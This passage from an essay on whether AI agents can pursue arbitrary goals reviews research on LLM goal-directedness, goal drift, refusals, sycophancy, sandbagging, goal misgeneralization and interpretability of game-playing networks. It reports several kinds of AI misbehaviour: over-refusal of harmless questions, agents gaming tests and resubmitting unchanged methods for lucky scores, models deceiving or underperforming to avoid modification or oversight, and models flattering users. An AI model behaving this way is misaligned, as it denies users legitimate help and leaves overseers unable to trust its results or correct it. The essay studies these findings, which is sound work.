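These figures fall well short of METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 16 minutes and 41 times Google's of about nine minutes. The comparison relies on extrapolation, and employees may sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could finish. But METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

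Whether a program can check an objective has little to do with how moral or strange the objective is. A program can check a count of paperclips far more easily than the fairness of a policy. Current training methods therefore seem to favor objectives with measurable results, including some that no sensible person would want.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model can do poorly on a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities to pursue the goal it is given. They first measured each model's abilities on small subtasks, then gave it tasks that combined those subtasks and required it to gather information, think carefully and carry out a plan.

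Suppose a model has to pick the tallest of five blocks using a ruler that gives slightly wrong readings. The subtasks show that it can measure a block repeatedly and average the readings, which should let it pick the right block 90% of the time. On the full task, it measures each block once and is right 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the model achieved 40 of the 70 percentage points above guessing that its abilities allow, or about 57%.

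Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its raw performance. Motivational prompts made only a moderate difference. These models date from early 2025, and agents that now complete week-long tasks are probably more persistent. The study still shows that a language model can understand an objective and have the skills for it without fully using them, whereas a classical planner stops early only when it reaches a limit that someone set.

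A model may also drift from its objective during a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their standing instructions and then put them in situations that favored competing goals. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. As the text grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

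An old objective may persist in the agent's record of the session. The agent's weights contain nothing specific to the task, but the record contains everything the agent has done so far, and a model trained to continue text may continue its own past behavior. A user who changes the task halfway through a long session should therefore expect more interference from the old task than one who starts a new session. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's users should empty its database before they change the evaluator.

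### Aims that training leaves in place

A planner will search for a plan to reach any goal that its language can express, but a language-model agent may refuse a request it understands and could fulfil, because its developers trained it to turn down harmful tasks. Such a refusal works like a standing objective that takes priority over the prompt. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to do this training, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a short list of written principles and then trains on the results.

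Such an objective can have crude boundaries. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* from harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Some models then refused many of these questions, apparently because of individual words in them. Like the robot that grasped at a missing bottle, they were responding to a cue that had usually been reliable in training.

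Other standing tendencies are unintended results of training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants consistently shaped their answers to please the user. Human ratings were a likely cause, since people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings learns to please users, and can keep doing so even when a user asks for honest criticism.

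Agents also game tests. METR has to use both software and human reviewers to search for runs in which an agent passed the automatic check without doing the task, and it rescores some of them. The automated safety researchers did something similar when they resubmitted unchanged methods to try for a higher score by chance. AlphaEvolve's loopholes were different because the evaluator was the system's actual objective, whereas a language-model agent is given a request in words, often with explicit rules. When the agent pursues the score instead, the most natural explanation is that earlier training rewarded passing checks, much as the robot's old table of values kept leading it to the old charger.

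In some experiments, models have behaved deceptively or deliberately underperformed, arguably to avoid modification or oversight, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

### Models told to do badly

A user can also ask a model to fail deliberately. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still answering general questions well, and both models could do it. The prompt reverses the objective for only some questions, so the model has to work out which objective applies to each one.

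Doing badly on purpose can take as much knowledge as doing well. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest. It should score 85%. If it deliberately misses every question it knows, its score falls to 5%. A model that knows nothing scores about 25% whether it tries to do well or badly. To score 50%, the first model would have to answer correctly on about 56% of the questions it knows and deliberately miss the others.

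The researchers also trained models to aim for particular scores, which worked, but they had only moderate success in training a model to give the same answers as a weaker one. To imitate a particular weaker model, it has to predict that model's mistakes, and being good at the task isn't enough for that.

These results are somewhat better evidence of transfer than the results from models that learned wrong answers from a reversed reward, because here the reversal required no training. But a multiple-choice test has no opponent and needs no long plan, so failing one on purpose is closer to losing quickly at chess than to forcing an unwilling opponent to win.

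### A planner for any task or an agent with its own aims

These findings fit two descriptions of a language-model agent. It may be a planner that will work on almost any task, with refusals and flattery as isolated exceptions. Or it may have standing aims, such as giving answers that its training would have rewarded, and take on assigned tasks because they serve those aims. In the second case, a new prompt would change only what Bostrom calls an instrumental goal, not the agent's final goal.

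The two descriptions make the same predictions for most tasks, since training rewarded completing the task. Their predictions differ when a request conflicts with that training. Deliberate failure on tests supports the planner description, because the model gave wrong answers even though training had favored correct ones. Gaming a test against explicit instructions fits the other description better, as does the finding that a model's effort stays fairly constant across tasks and responds only moderately to encouragement. Neither description has to be exact, because a trained network may not have any single aim.

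If the second description is largely right, the wide range of tasks is weaker support for the orthogonality thesis than it appears. The thesis is about final goals, and an agent may have the same final goal when it writes software as when it designs proteins. Better evidence would come from changing the agent's standing aims, which requires training. For example, o3-mini models turned malicious after OpenAI rewarded them for bad advice, although they also became less coherent and so lost some of their skill.

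Language-model agents also come closer than any chess program to the kind of system Müller and Cannon had in mind. They can describe their own objective, discuss whether it is worth pursuing and decline it. But they mostly decline according to standards that developers chose and trained into them. This fits Häggström's reply that an agent judges a goal by standards it already has, and gives little support to the idea that intelligence alone produces those standards.

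## Maze and game agents whose goals are bound up with their skills

A user gives a language-model agent its task as text, though training may also have given the agent aims of its own. Many game-playing networks receive only the screen or the board, with no input for a task, and training put their objective into the same weights as their skill. Some of these networks are small enough that researchers can look for the objective inside the network and try to change it there.

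### Explicit and amortized planning

Faced with a situation *x*, an explicit planner compares possible plans and returns the one that its current objective scores highest:

plan(x) = argmax U(x, y).

Here U(x, y) is the score of plan *y*, and argmax picks the *y* with the highest score. An amortized planner returns the output of a trained network instead:

plan(x) = f(x; φ).

The weights φ come from earlier training, which adjusted them until the network's answers did well on many examples. Replacing U changes the explicit planner's next answer but not the amortized planner's, because U affected the amortized planner only through the training that produced φ.

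Beren Millidge sets out this distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Training an amortized planner takes a lot of computing, but each later answer takes little, so the average computing per answer falls as the network is used more. Millidge expects an explicit planner, given enough time, to be able to find the best plan for a situation unlike any it has met. An amortized planner, in Millidge's view, has to generalize from its training data, and extra computing mostly brings it closer to the patterns in that data.

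One commenter on the essay gave an example from language models. A developer with a reward model can train the language model on its scores, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. The second method takes more computation per answer, but the developer can switch to a different reward model without retraining the language model.

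Many strong systems combine both kinds of planning. AlphaZero, for example, searches at every move but relies on a network that learned one objective in advance.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a chess program can play with amortized planning alone. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

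The table compares it with other programs, with and without their usual search. The ratings come from a tournament among them. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games.

| Program | Search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move prior only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value estimate only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
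| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move prior only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value estimate only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It nearly matched AlphaZero's full search on puzzles, partly because of a training method from *Stop Regressing* (2024). But search still added more than 400 rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

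*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network plays at grandmaster level without search, using only its move prior. The top engines still search, however. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, which aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

Planning in advance can take a lot of computing. To label the training data for Ruoss and colleagues' network, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 8,864 days without parallel processing. It would do the same amount of searching to choose a move in all 530 million positions. At 40 moves per game, the network would have to play about 13 million games to save as much searching as its labels required, even ignoring the computing used to train and run it.

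All those labels describe the chance of winning at ordinary chess, so a different objective would require new ones. Making the program play the move with the lowest predicted chance of winning would give it the same weakness as the inverted chess engines.

### Millidge's argument that flexibility is expensive

Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is Expensive*, argues that this trade-off is general. In a fully modular agent, an engineer can replace the world model, the planner or the reward function without changing the other two, but the agent has to plan from scratch at every step. Training a value function or a policy avoids most of that computation but ties the agent to one reward function. An agent trained only on reward can save even more computation by ignoring everything in its surroundings that doesn't affect that reward. If the reward changes, however, it can't recover the information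 it ignored.

An agent that must be ready for any goal can't take these shortcuts. It has to learn facts that matter only for goals it may never receive, and it can't specialize in patterns that recur in one task. Millidge therefore expects real systems to fall between full flexibility and full specialization. How steep the trade-off is could determine whether future AI consists of a few very general systems or many specialized ones.

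Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents someone could design, whereas Millidge's argument is about one agent that switches goals while running. Millidge accepted the point and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name for the ability to switch goals. The argument is therefore compatible with the thesis, but it is a good reason to expect that many efficient agents will be hard to redirect.

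Another reader thought that models trained on human text have this flexibility to a limited extent, because they can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have. A third pointed out that the goals that come easily to a system aren't necessarily safe. Friendly conversation may come easily to a chatbot, but seeking power may come more easily to an agent trained to win long strategic games.

Millidge also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, but this is weaker support because the theorem concerns average performance over all possible problems, and goals in the same world have a lot in common. A robot needs to know how boxes slide whether it has to push one left or right. In the *Hindsight Experience Replay* experiments, a robot arm even learned faster when it practised many goals than when it practised one. The drawback of flexibility is much clearer in computing time, since V-JEPA 2-AC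 spent far longer planning one movement than π0.7 spends on a whole sequence of movements.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

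The reward function hadn't changed, since the agent earned a reward only for getting the coin in both sets of levels. But going right had always led to the coin during training, so an agent that learned to go right earned just as much as one that learned to find coins. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The robots that went for the alphabet soup when told to fetch the tomato sauce failed in a similar way.

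Training left the agent with more than one substitute objective. The value function, which guided the policy's training, gave high values to the end of the level, with no noticeable difference when a coin was visible. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the value was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right in all 114 cases. Only the policy chooses actions, so correcting the trained agent's value function would not have changed what the agent did.

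In a game with keys and chests, an agent learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to its real objective. It earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key, and it trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half were useless.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test for telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares how well two kinds of explanation predict an agent's path τ:

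p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d).

The first sum covers agents that pursue various reward functions R, and the second covers fixed rules *d* with no goal. η is how plausible each explanation was beforehand. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck after its starting point moved. The sums quickly become too large to calculate in more complicated environments.

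Agents were much less likely to run past the coin if it had been placed randomly in just 2% of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels, without any reward information there.

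### Editing the maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzed one of these networks. During its training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five corner. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and that corner, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby, and straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps.

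The network processes the image through *channels*, each a grid of numbers, called activations, that covers the whole maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, and the researchers found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. When they replaced these 11 channels' activations with ones from another maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

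The most striking edit set a single activation to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding place in the maze. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated

P = [π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₜ)]^(1/t),

where π(a₁) to π(aₜ) are the probabilities of the *t* correct moves on the direct route. P is therefore a typical probability per move. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11.

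These figures make the edits look more effective than they were. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-move route without an error only about 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% with 0.695. It can recover from errors, so it may arrive more often than that. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers had not found.

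The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by recording the activations with and without the cheese and taking the difference. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely.

These edits may not change the agent's goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edits may change where the network detects cheese without changing its tendency to approach it. Either way, they can send the agent to a different square, but they cannot be used to specify an objective such as visiting every square or staying away from the walls.

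### Plans inside Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A network called DRC learned to play from reward alone, without a world model or search program, but it rivals MuZero at the game. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for the plans with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps, and in some levels the network replaced a blocked route with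 a longer one that worked.

The researchers then changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. In both kinds of level, the agent normally chose the short route. Each probe had learned a pattern of activations *w* for "never goes here" and for each direction. Adding the right pattern to the activations *g* at a few squares,

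g′ = g + w,

could make the agent take the long route. At the network's last layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. Random patterns of a similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method by which a DRC network makes its plans:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as the beginnings of routes.
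2. It extends the routes square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. If two routes for a box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The network stores its plans in 59 channels. When the researchers erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. When they did the same to the other 37 channels, it fell by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers used what they had learned about it to make it solve a 40-by-40 level. They did this by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

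The network's internal scoring differs from its training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training, but the activations that represent a route don't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that route connects a box to a target first, and the researchers were able to make it take the longer one. They describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

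### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in the Leela network that proposes moves. In positions where Leela identified a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing activations on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines at once, though both depended strongly on the position.

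Millidge had thought that powerful search would be hard to fit into a network that processes its input a fixed number of times. The Leela results show that at least some look-ahead fits, but not that the network depends on it for every move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that Leela's network "forgets" how to solve and concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

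### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

If a trained network contains a general search process, an engineer might be able to give it a new objective directly. John Wentworth proposes this as a way to align AI systems in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The engineer would:

1. find the network's internal concept for the desired objective, such as what the user intends;
2. find the search process;
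3. rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

This method would remove the risk that training leaves a system with the wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun. It assumes that the network has concepts close enough to human ones and a search process that can take different targets. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, because someone would still have to choose the right objective, and a small mistake could be disastrous.

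Critics in the comments doubted the second assumption because search is slow without good shortcuts, and training favors shortcuts that suit the training objective. One gave the example of Stockfish, whose evaluation and endgame tables would be of little use for maximizing its pawns. Wentworth replied that a system can generate shortcuts for each new goal by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. The planner FF does much the same by ignoring that actions can make facts false. But people designed FF for arbitrary goals, and a network trained on one goal doesn't need to learn anything so general.

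Wentworth also argued that people have a retargetable search process, since one employee can organize events, find emergency housing and ship books abroad. The main critic accepted that an AI could be built with such a search, one that calls itself to solve smaller problems, but expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training.

The original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, calls the single-activation edit "Locally retargeting the search". That overstates the result, because the experiments show that the network tracks cheese but not that it searches for a route. The agent also sometimes did not go to the edited location. An engineer who wanted full control would have to find every part of the network that steers the agent toward the old goal.

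The Sokoban results are better evidence that a trained network can contain a search. But the edits changed the route, not the goal, since the boxes still had to reach the same targets. The network gets the positions of those targets from the image, so moving a target there gives it a new destination without any edit to the network. A closer test of Wentworth's idea would change the network's internal record of the targets and check whether it pushes the boxes somewhere else. Even if it did, the method that Taufeeque and colleagues found extends routes across a grid and has no obvious way to represent another kind of objective.

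The chess results also suggest that if learned preferences can override look-ahead, giving the look-ahead a new objective won't reliably change the moves.

### Retraining for a new objective

Retraining doesn't require finding the goal inside the network. It can also take far fewer samples than training from scratch, because many skills are useful for both the old and new objectives. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin can already jump over obstacles. In the grid-world experiments with universal value functions, earlier training on other goals cut the number of samples needed for new ones by a factor of about 100.

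Langosco and colleagues mixed the random coins into CoinRun training from the beginning, so their 2% result doesn't measure this saving. But it shows that a small amount of varied data can prevent a mistake that would otherwise require retraining or an edit.

Much of the work of giving the search-free chess network a new objective would be labeling. If retraining needed only a hundredth as many labels, as in the grid world, Ruoss and colleagues' 8,864 days of labeling would fall to about 89. The reduction could be much smaller, since two goals on a small grid usually have more in common than playing chess to win and playing it to lose.
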